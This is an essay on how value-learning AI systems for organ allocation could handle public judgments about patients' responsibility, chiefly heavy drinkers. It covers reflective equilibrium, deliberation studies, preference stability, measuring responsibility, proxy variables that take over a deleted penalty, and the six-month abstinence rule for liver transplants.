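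Citizens' juries can then discuss the screened judgments, and a smaller group of policymakers and experts compares them with the main ethical theories. The group should dismiss even a popular view if it conflicts with all or most reasonable theories. If several theories support a popular view, there is a strong case for letting it shape policy. Savulescu and colleagues apply this method to the Moral Machine, using Kantian, utilitarian and contractualist ethics. The preference for sparing women conflicts with all three. Two of them support saving the greater number, which the public also strongly favours, so Savulescu and colleagues keep that preference.

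The screening depends heavily on the judgment of whoever does it. Savulescu and colleagues decided that the Moral Machine's results were probably robust, though Bigman and Gray had already shown that many of the preferences no longer held once people could choose equal treatment.

Savulescu and colleagues mention organ allocation as a future use of their method, but they do not apply it to drinkers. They say that moral theories may diverge widely on responsibility. A utilitarian would care only about the consequences of favouring the patient who was not at fault, so she would have no reason to prefer an abstainer to a drinker with the same prospects if favouring abstainers deterred nobody from drinking. A luck egalitarian would still have a reason to prefer the abstainer, while a strict egalitarian, who wants everyone to have the same chance, would toss a coin.

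Contractualism's position on desert is less clear. Savulescu and colleagues write that contractualists can appeal directly to what people deserve, but elsewhere they apply the theory by asking what you would choose if you didn't know which of the people involved you were. If you might be either the drinker or the abstainer, and only one can live, your chance of survival is 50% whichever of them the rule favours. They reject sex as a criterion because you would want each sex to have an equal chance, and the same reasoning seems to give the drinker an equal chance too. A contractualist who wants to hold his drinking against him needs another argument, perhaps that he could not reasonably object to a rule that gave him fair warning.

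Some theories therefore support the public's preference and others reject it, and Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for resolving such cases. They suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views, and giving public attitudes a greater role where reasonable people disagree. A screened preference against heavy drinkers might then become policy largely because philosophers cannot agree about it. The low priority that Neuberger and colleagues' respondents gave the prisoner would be harder to justify, because a luck egalitarian has no reason to count a crime unrelated to his illness against him, and a utilitarian would care only about what he might do in future.

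Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, says it is still "not exactly clear" whether to change the theory or the intuition when they conflict. But he shows how a policy could limit the damage from a wrong choice. With Dominic Wilkinson, he designed a procedure for allocating ventilators in a pandemic. To try to save the most people, it first considers each patient's chance of survival and how long they would need the ventilator. It turns to optional criteria only if there are still too few ventilators, and Savulescu lists responsibility among the possibilities. A transplant program built this way would use past drinking to choose between patients only after comparing the medical benefits.

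### What discussion does to views about drinkers

If people would give the same answers after careful thought, neither proposal would do much more than a well-designed survey. The most direct test is *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting in health care*, which Paul Dolan, Richard Cookson and Brian Ferguson published in the *BMJ* in 1999. They recruited 60 patients at random from two general practices in the north of England and divided them into ten small groups, which each met twice, a fortnight apart. The patients filled in a questionnaire at the start of the first meeting and at the end of the second. About half initially wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but many of them no longer did after the discussions.

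Dolan and colleagues had no comparison group that answered the questionnaire twice without discussion. Some people change their answers anyway, but random changes would not produce this result. If 30 of the 60 started out favouring a penalty and everyone had a 15% chance of switching sides, an average of four or five people would move in each direction, and the number favouring a penalty would stay about the same.

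Social pressure is a more serious worry. It is easier to condemn smokers on a questionnaire than in a small group where some people may smoke. A designer who wants people's considered views needs to know whether participants found a better reason or only became more polite. Asking them again in private a few months later would help.

The question also concerned health care in general, so participants did not have to deny treatment to a particular non-drinker. Discussion might help a drinker less when he and a non-drinker need the same liver, because reflection that makes people more sympathetic to him could also remind them of what the other patient would lose.

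NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, has also consulted its Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public who heard evidence and debated questions of value before giving advice. The council advised NICE not to consider whether a condition was self-inflicted. *Social Value Judgements*, which sets out NICE's principles, says that NICE should not deny people care because their behaviour may have caused their condition, but may consider behaviour that makes a treatment less effective or worse value for money. NICE might therefore consider the risk that a drinker will relapse, but it should not hold his past drinking against him.

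The council's advice shows the view a group reached, which is weaker evidence than a change in its members' views. NICE also usually decides whether to fund a treatment for everyone with a condition, and seldom has to choose between two people who need the same organ. Its principle is consistent with the view that hospitals should treat drinkers whenever they can, which even most people who would give drinkers lower priority accept.

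*Solidarity and cost management*, a study of Swiss citizens' views on health insurance, reports that in earlier American research, discussion led people to give more priority to the uninsured and to the social and economic causes of ill health. These findings do not concern fault, though someone who comes to see poverty as a cause of illness may blame the sick less. The American participants also became more willing to abide by a group decision they had not favoured, which would be useful to a hospital whichever rule it adopted.

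Deliberation also takes much longer than a survey, so fewer people can take part. Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues (2020), in *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*, studied a forum where 24 citizens discussed eight cases over three weekends. A designer who relied on a forum would get answers that people had considered more carefully, but would know less about how widely the public shared them. One compromise would be to use a forum to find out which arguments change people's minds, then present those arguments in a larger survey.

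### Answering the same dilemma ten times

People can also change their answers without having learned anything. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave participants 60 kidney dilemmas in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six dilemmas appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second, excluding anyone who had answered fewer than 300 dilemmas.

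Participants almost never changed their answers to easy dilemmas. On dilemmas that divided people, they departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time. The first study included one such dilemma, which set drinking against crime. Before diagnosis, one patient had two alcoholic drinks a day, and he had no children and no criminal record. The other did not drink, had one child and had committed two serious crimes. Both would gain 20 years of life. Participants chose the patient with the criminal record 59% of the time, and 12 of the 19 participants never changed their answer across sessions. In two other dilemmas, the drinker had both the clean record and the children, and participants chose the drinker about 92% of the time.

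Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants typically took eight seconds over their unusual answers and six over their usual ones. They were also less consistent when a model of their choices gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they changed their answers because the decision was hard. Some may have had no preference. A person who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each day without contradicting herself, and a program should record her view as indifference.

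Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the first study, two models of the same person agreed on about 81% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 75%. Much of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule throughout agreed on only 88% of pairs. The small gap between 81% and 75% therefore doesn't show that people disagree with themselves almost as much as with each other.

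*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes repeatedly sampling people's preferences about who should receive a kidney, so that the result is more likely to reflect deeply held views. Repetition reduces the effect of passing moods. But if people waver mainly over close calls, it will do little to change a strong preference against heavy drinkers. None of the repeated dilemmas tested this by varying drinking alone. Someone who dislikes drinkers may also give the same answer in all ten sessions without ever examining that dislike.

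### The reasons people give

Interviews can reveal reasons that repeated choices leave out. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Participants disagreed about whether past smoking and drinking should count, and those who wanted to count them had different reasons. One said it should "absolutely matter" if the patient had known of a warning. Another wanted patients to have such habits under some control before being considered for a kidney. Others would disregard the past, or check whether the patient had been treated for addiction.

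The participant who cared about warnings and the one who cared about control might both have ranked the heavier drinker second if they had been shown only drinks per day. A value learner that collected their reasons could apply each participant's reasons to a case the survey didn't include.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds as they talked. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two reconsidered whether dependants should count. Another had said working hours after a transplant shouldn't matter, then decided they were a sign of the patient's quality of life. None of the changes that Keswani and colleagues describe concerned drinking. This is weak evidence that views about drinking are fixed, because participants stated an opinion about it but never had to apply it to the pairs of patients they chose between.

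Some participants who worried that a feature might be unfair kept it but revised how it should count, suggesting that it get a low weight or be used only to break ties. Public reflection might therefore lead to something like the limited rules that philosophers have defended, in which past conduct matters but seldom decides who gets an organ.

### Who decides what counts as informed

A critic can object that whoever defines "informed and unbiased" decides the outcome. A hospital could tell respondents that alcoholism runs in families and often begins in youth, or that some patients have refused several offers of treatment. Both statements can be true, and they would probably push opinion in opposite directions. What counts as bias is also disputed. Kennett regards much disapproval of patients' habits as stigma, while most people in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys thought it was proper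 to consider alcohol abuse. Marshall, who predicted that an informed public would reject the death penalty, was already convinced that it was wrong.

In the collective version, the outcome can depend on which theories the experts consult. A panel that consults luck egalitarianism will find more support for penalising drinkers than one that leaves it out. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may choose theories that match their own biases. They prefer theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, but accept that a policy loses legitimacy if those theories are unconnected to what the public thinks.

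Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they are not imposing a standard from outside, because people already criticise one another's moral judgments as ignorant, confused or biased, even if they forget to apply the same test to themselves. For them, a correction counts when the new information is relevant and the respondent agrees that it is. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants seemed to want this kind of help. They worried that they were biased, for instance because being parents made them favour patients with children, and they hoped that an AI system would be more objective. But another participant feared that such a system would not think as they did and might set different priorities.

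The reply is convincing for mistakes of fact, since a respondent who learns that two patients have the same prospects can decide for herself whether to change her answer. It is less convincing for bias, because someone who sincerely believes that drinkers have a weaker claim will not accept that her belief is a prejudice, and a program that removed it would be applying somebody else's standard.

Designers can reduce the problem by making the corrections public. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a language-model system that records where an intuition conflicts with a principle and how the final judgment emerged, so that people can challenge each step. The paper claims that people can audit this procedure, not that it establishes moral truth. A hospital could also show respondents the corrected rule and ask whether they accept it, instead of predicting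 their considered view.

Researchers could test the choice of facts in a similar way. They could ask supporters and opponents of a penalty to each write a briefing, then give the two briefings to different groups. If both groups became more lenient towards drinkers, the designer could be fairly confident that the leniency did not come from one side's presentation of the facts. If each group moved towards the side that had briefed it, there would be no single informed opinion for a value learner to follow.

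## Measuring responsibility, and removing it from a model

If the public settled on a considered view about drinkers, a hospital would still have to apply it to real patients. The hospital would need to know who had control, who knew the risks and who had a fair chance to act otherwise if it wanted to take responsibility into account. If it wanted to exclude responsibility, it would need to be sure that the program was not penalising drinkers through other information in their records.

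### One cigarette and twenty years of smoking

Philosophers usually ask whether one person was responsible for one act. Brown and Savulescu (2019), in *Responsibility in healthcare across time and agents*, point out that lifestyle illness seldom comes from one act. A single cigarette does almost no harm, so a man's responsibility for smoking it tells us little about his responsibility for heart disease decades later. They therefore add a third condition to knowledge and control, which concerns how regularly a person met the other two over the years. A hospital could set each condition at a different level:

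| Condition | Strict | Moderate | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understands the consequences well and how to avoid them | Understands them partly, or doesn't apply them to himself | Understands little |
| Control | Complete and easy | General, with some struggle and occasional failure | Poor |
| Regularity | Had both every time | Had both on many or some occasions | Rarely or never had both |

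A well-informed smoker who can resist a cigarette on some days but not others counts as responsible for his smoking if a hospital requires control on some occasions, but not if it requires control on all of them. Two hospitals could therefore agree on every fact about him and still classify him differently. Brown and Savulescu don't say how much control to require, and the kidney surveys didn't include a question about it.

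Time also raises a question about identity. Many smokers start in adolescence and fall ill around retirement, and it is debatable whether a man of 65 is fully responsible for what he did at 15. On the other hand, someone who knows he can't resist alcohol at home could throw it out while sober. If he doesn't, he may be responsible for drinking that he later can't control.

Other people may also share responsibility for a patient's health. In one of Brown and Savulescu's examples, Jill is trying to lose weight, but her partner Jack does most of the cooking. They think Jack may be partly responsible for what she eats because, unlike the chef in her work cafeteria, he shares her goal and owes her some support. Jill's medical record will show only her weight, so it can't be used to measure Jack's share of the responsibility.

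### Temptation and money

Levy (2019) replies in *Applying Brown and Savulescu* that the condition about time excuses many people, especially poor people. Some habits become dangerous after only a few lapses. For instance, a single slip can undo months of abstinence from an addictive drug because it makes further abstinence difficult. Poorer neighbourhoods also tend to have more fast food outlets, so their residents face more temptations. Self-control fluctuates, and someone who is tempted more often is more likely to be tempted at a weak moment.

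Suppose two people each give in to 2% of temptations, but one faces 10 a week and the other faces 50. If the temptations are independent, their chances of at least one lapse in a week are:

10 temptations: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

50 temptations: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

These figures are invented, but they show how two people with the same self-control can have very different histories. A hospital could not correct for this by looking up incomes alone. *The role of financial strain and self-control in explaining health behaviours* found that people under great financial strain had less healthy habits whatever their income. This is an association, and part of it may arise because unhealthy habits cost money and so add to the strain.

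*The Myth of Zero-Sum Responsibility* argues the opposite, that people who cause their own illness typically do meet the standard tests. Under one test, a person has control if she would act differently given a strong enough reason. An ordinary thief passes because she would stop if she were sure of being caught, while a kleptomaniac who would steal no matter what fails. Most heavy drinkers would probably pass too. But the paper accepts that control comes in degrees, so addiction and poverty can reduce a patient's responsibility without removing it, which a yes-or-no database entry can't record.

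Luck also affects which drinkers fall ill. According to *Clinical outcomes of early versus standard liver transplantation*, only 15–20% of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis during their lifetime, so those who do have been unlucky compared with most, even if they knew the risks and could control their drinking.

### Presuming that patients are responsible

Chan and colleagues would deal with this uncertainty through a general policy, written by experts, that presumes responsibility and lets patients argue for exceptions. A kidney patient would usually have time to make her case, since dialysis can keep her alive for a while. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder for a COVID-19 patient who needs a ventilator at once.

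How many patients such a policy would wrong depends on the quality of the evidence and on how many patients are really responsible. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 patients have a history of heavy drinking and 30% of them are truly responsible for their illness. The hospital's records classify patients in both groups correctly 80% of the time:

responsible and penalised = 300 × 0.80 = 240

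not responsible but penalised = 700 × 0.20 = 140

share of penalties that are wrong = 140 ÷ (240 + 140) = 37%

The records would also miss 60 responsible patients, which would disadvantage rivals who may have had a stronger claim. If 70% of the patients were responsible, only about 10% of the penalties would be wrong. Nobody can find out which figure is closer to the truth. Researchers can check a blood test against a biopsy, but they have no independent way to establish who was responsible, so a hospital could never confirm that its records were right 80% of the time.

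A presumption of responsibility could produce more errors than the records did. Suppose none of the 300 responsible patients wins an exception, but only half of the other 700 do. The hospital then penalises 650 people, 350 of them (54%) wrongly. The patients with the best excuses may also have the most trouble presenting them, since severe addiction, mental illness and a poor education make it harder to argue a case.

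Exceptions would also intrude on patients' privacy. To excuse someone, a hospital might have to ask when she began drinking, whether her parents drank, what her doctors told her and how she was living at the time. A woman who drank after childhood abuse would have to disclose the abuse or lose the excuse. *Responsibility and the limits of patient choice* mentions the further objection that finding out who is responsible might cost as much as the policy saved. Kidney patients are not ranked to save money, but the investigations would still take staff away from treating people.

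### Counting only a refused offer

A hospital could avoid most of these questions by considering only how a patient responded to a good offer of help, not how she fell ill. De Marco, Douglas and Savulescu (2021), in *Healthcare, Responsibility and Golden Opportunities*, call such an offer a golden opportunity. It must improve the patient's health without requiring her to give up much else that she values. She must realistically be able to accept it, with support and without an unreasonable burden. The hospital must also have told her the risks of refusing, including any effect on her future treatment.

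De Marco and colleagues give the example of Jim, who grew up in poverty among smokers and has tried to quit several times and failed. His lungs are failing, and he may eventually need a transplant. His doctors offer him nicotine gum, patches or discounted e-cigarettes, along with professional and peer support. If Jim refuses, the hospital knows that he understood the risk and had a reasonable alternative, because it explained the risk and offered the alternative. De Marco and colleagues think the hospital could then be justified in giving him somewhat lower priority for treatment related to smoking, though they do not defend refusing him treatment altogether.

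The offer has to suit the person. *Solidarity and Responsibility in Health Care* notes that nobody can demand 10,000 steps a day from a long-distance lorry driver, or fresh cooking every evening from a single parent with two jobs. De Marco and colleagues say there is no golden opportunity to refuse if an addiction is so strong that no feasible support would give the patient enough control. They would also forgive a few cigarettes during a stressful month, and reduce the penalty where the change is harder to make. Even so, a clinic can give Jim e-cigarettes but not different friends or a different neighbourhood, and Levy thinks opportunities to leave a tempting environment are rare.

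A refusal is also weak evidence about who caused the illness. Suppose a man has smoked for 20 years and refused an offer five years ago. He may be responsible for the last five years of smoking, but doctors can't tell whether those years or the previous fifteen gave him cancer. De Marco and colleagues therefore want hospitals to judge what patients do after the offer and disregard how their health turns out.

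This rule is much narrower than the public seems to want. In Chan and colleagues' second experiment, one patient had stopped his unhealthy behaviour after his diagnosis, but most participants still gave the kidney to his rival. The rule would not penalise that patient. A hospital that adopted it would follow the public's judgment about people who refuse to change, but not about people who changed too late.

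The rule would require records of what the hospital offered, what support it gave and how the patient responded, which is less than a general inquiry into responsibility would need. But somebody would still have to check whether Jim was smoking. De Marco and colleagues also ask what to do about patients who receive more offers because they see their doctors more often or speak more openly about their habits. If refusals counted against people, those patients could build up a worse record than someone who avoided doctors or lied to them. De Marco and colleagues leave open whether any such policy would be too intrusive.

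### How a deleted penalty comes back

A designer who finds all this unworkable may decide to ignore past drinking. The obvious method is to delete it from the data before fitting the model, but this can fail with data on real patients because their characteristics are correlated.

Suppose that a hospital trains a program on its committee's past decisions, and that a linear model fits the committee's priority scores:

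priority = b0 + b1 × missed appointments + b2 × heavy drinking

Heavy drinking is 1 for patients with that history and 0 for everyone else. If the designers delete it and fit the model again, the weight on missed appointments becomes:

new weight = b1 + b2 × d

Here d is the slope of the removed attribute on the retained one, in this case the rise in the share of heavy drinkers with each additional missed appointment. If the committee took off 1 point for each missed appointment and 10 points for heavy drinking, and d is 0.1, the new weight is −1 + (−10 × 0.1) = −2, which doubles the penalty for missing an appointment. A nurse who never drinks but missed four appointments because of night shifts now loses 8 points instead of 4, while a heavy drinker who kept every appointment loses none.

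A diagnosis can absorb even more of the penalty. Suppose the other attribute in the model is a diagnosis of alcohol-related liver disease, which the committee ignored, so b1 is 0. If the share of heavy drinkers is 90 percentage points higher among patients with the diagnosis than among those without it, the new weight on the diagnosis is 0 + (−10 × 0.9) = −9, or nine-tenths of the deleted penalty.

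*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) concludes that leaving out sensitive attributes is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent unequal outcomes. It gives the example of Amazon, which said it had not used data on race to decide where to offer free same-day delivery, though other variables could have acted as proxies for race. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) describes a better method, illustrated with a salary model that penalises one ethnic group. The designers fit the model with ethnicity included, so that education gets its correct weight, and then replace the ethnicity component with the same constant for everybody. In the hospital's case, the weight on missed appointments would stay at −1, but the hospital would have to record which patients were heavy drinkers so that the program could stop penalising them.

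Designers can check whether a variable is a proxy by comparing its weight in models fitted with and without the deleted attribute. Here the change from −1 to −2 would show that half of the new penalty stands in for drinking. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) warns that this comparison can be unreliable with lasso regression, a method that sets some weights to zero. When two variables carry much the same information, lasso may keep either one and drop the other.

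Some proxies may also be worth keeping. Missed appointments could predict missed medication, which would matter for the survival of a transplanted organ. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) presents a method for detecting proxies that allows for one variable whose use is justified. It leaves cases with several such variables to future work, though medical forecasts usually use several.

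### What random profiles can't prevent

Survey designers can avoid the statistical problem by choosing which patients to describe. Among the eight patients in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, half of the 30-year-olds and half of the 70-year-olds drank heavily. The slope d was therefore zero, so deleting drinking from a linear model would not change the weight on age. The Bradley-Terry model is not linear, so deleting drinking could make the other differences somewhat larger or smaller, but it would not shift the penalty for drinking onto age.

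Randomising the profiles does not, however, control what respondents assume about details the profiles leave out. Suppose a survey describes a patient with liver failure and never mentions alcohol. A respondent who would take off 10 points for heavy drinking, and who guesses there is a 60% chance the patient drank heavily, may take off 6 points. The calculation is the same as before, but the correlation is now in the respondent's beliefs, so analysing the profiles will not reveal it. Chan and colleagues found that respondents do bring such assumptions, in this case about how much control people have over drinking.

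Designers could prevent some of this guessing by stating the cause of the illness, varying it at random and removing its effect afterwards, but they would then have to ask about the factor they wanted to exclude.

### Where to put the filter

Designers can filter out desert judgments at four points, and each leaves something behind.

| Place | What designers do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
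| Question list | Never mention past conduct | Fault that respondents infer from a diagnosis or a job |
| Data | Delete the record of drinking | Proxies that take over the penalty |
| Fitted weights | Fit the model with drinking, then give everyone the same value for it | Blame for conduct that nobody recorded |
| Final decision | Check whether a patient's conduct changed the result, and override it if so | Proxies, and patients who never reached the list |

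To filter the fitted weights from the kidney survey, designers could merge the scores of each pair of patients who differ only in drinking. Since the model depends on ratios, the suitable average is the square root of the product of the two scores. For healthy 30-year-olds, that is:

√(1.000 × 0.103) = 0.32

The same calculation gives 0.092 for 30-year-olds who have had skin cancer, 0.028 for healthy 70-year-olds and 0.008 for 70-year-olds who have had skin cancer. Heavy and rare drinkers of the same age and health would now tie, and the program could choose between them at random. Merging the scores works because the survey covered every combination. A language model has no list of scores to merge, so designers would have to rely mainly on checking its decisions.

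They could check this by running the program twice, changing only the patient's drinking history. If the result changes, the program used that history. If the result stays the same, the program may still be using missed appointments as a proxy, since those are identical in both runs. Comparing how often former heavy drinkers and other patients receive organs would help reveal proxies, but a gap could also reflect real differences in prognosis.

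Merging the scores has a drawback of its own, because it removes worry about relapse along with blame. A designer who wants to account for relapse needs a separate estimate of how long the new organ will last. For drinkers, that estimate is likely to include facts about their past.

### Six months without a drink

The six-month abstinence rule was standard in liver transplant programmes for many years. It affected many people, and alcohol-related disease now accounts for 41.1% of adult liver recipients in the United States. According to *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation*, the wait had two purposes. It allowed time for the liver to recover, and it served as a practical measure of the patient's commitment to sobriety. Commitment can be a forward-looking reason, because a committed patient may be less likely to damage the new liver. But a doctor could also see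 six sober months as something a drinker must do to earn a new liver.

The hope of recovery has some support. *Steatotic liver disease and liver transplantation* reports that livers which improve with abstinence generally start to do so within three to six months. In a Spanish study of 420 patients, 9% left the waiting list because they had improved, while 13% left because they had worsened or died. Waiting therefore spares some people an operation and leaves a liver for someone else, but it makes little sense for patients who would die before completing the wait, as most patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis would once medical treatment has failed. In a 2011 study of such patients, 77% of those who had an early transplant were alive after six months, compared with 23% of similar patients who did not have one.

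The case for the wait as a test of future drinking is weaker. About a fifth of recipients drink again within several years, according to *Multifactor Risk Stratification for Post‐Transplant Alcohol Relapse*. But *Alcohol Relapse After Liver Transplantation* reports that multicentre studies found no clear link between the length of sobriety before a transplant and relapse afterwards. In an American study of 147 early transplants, 94% of patients were alive after one year and 84% after three. These results show that a fixed six-month wait excluded many people who would have benefited, although the patients were carefully selected and the survival rates may not hold for every drinker.

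*Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026* says that international guidance increasingly favours assessing each patient's drinking, mental health, insight and social circumstances, though programmes still differ in what they require. A programme that keeps the fixed rule for patients who can't survive the wait needs another justification, and blame is one possible justification. Brown and Savulescu describe a similar case in the British health service, where some local bodies made smokers quit and obese patients lose weight before referring them for planned surgery, despite a lack of evidence that smoking or obesity made those operations less beneficial.

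Individual assessment doesn't automatically separate blame from prognosis. One study found that a history of relapse about tripled the odds of harmful drinking after a transplant. But relapse is also a sign of addiction, which may reduce a patient's control and so her responsibility. Poverty could also worsen a patient's predicted outcome while reducing her responsibility, since some newer models of relapse risk include socioeconomic data. A program that considered only prognosis might rank a poor patient with a severe addiction below a prosperous one who drank just as much by choice. On the view that control matters to responsibility, this ranking wrongly favors the patient who is more to blame.

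Designers could use such cases to test what a program has learned from past decisions. They could give it two patients who drank equally, only one of whom was addicted, and state that both have the same prospects. If it ranks the addicted patient higher, it may have learned to penalise drinking that people could control. If it ranks the two equally, prognosis may explain its other rankings. If it ranks the patient without the addiction higher, it may not be using the stated prospects, or it may have learned a prejudice against addiction.

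These tests would miss patients whose doctors never refer them, because those patients would not appear in the allocation program's data. *Missed Diagnosis in Alcohol‐Related Hepatocellular Carcinoma* cites a finding that only 21% of eligible patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis were referred to a specialised transplant centre, and attributes this partly to negative perceptions of such patients.
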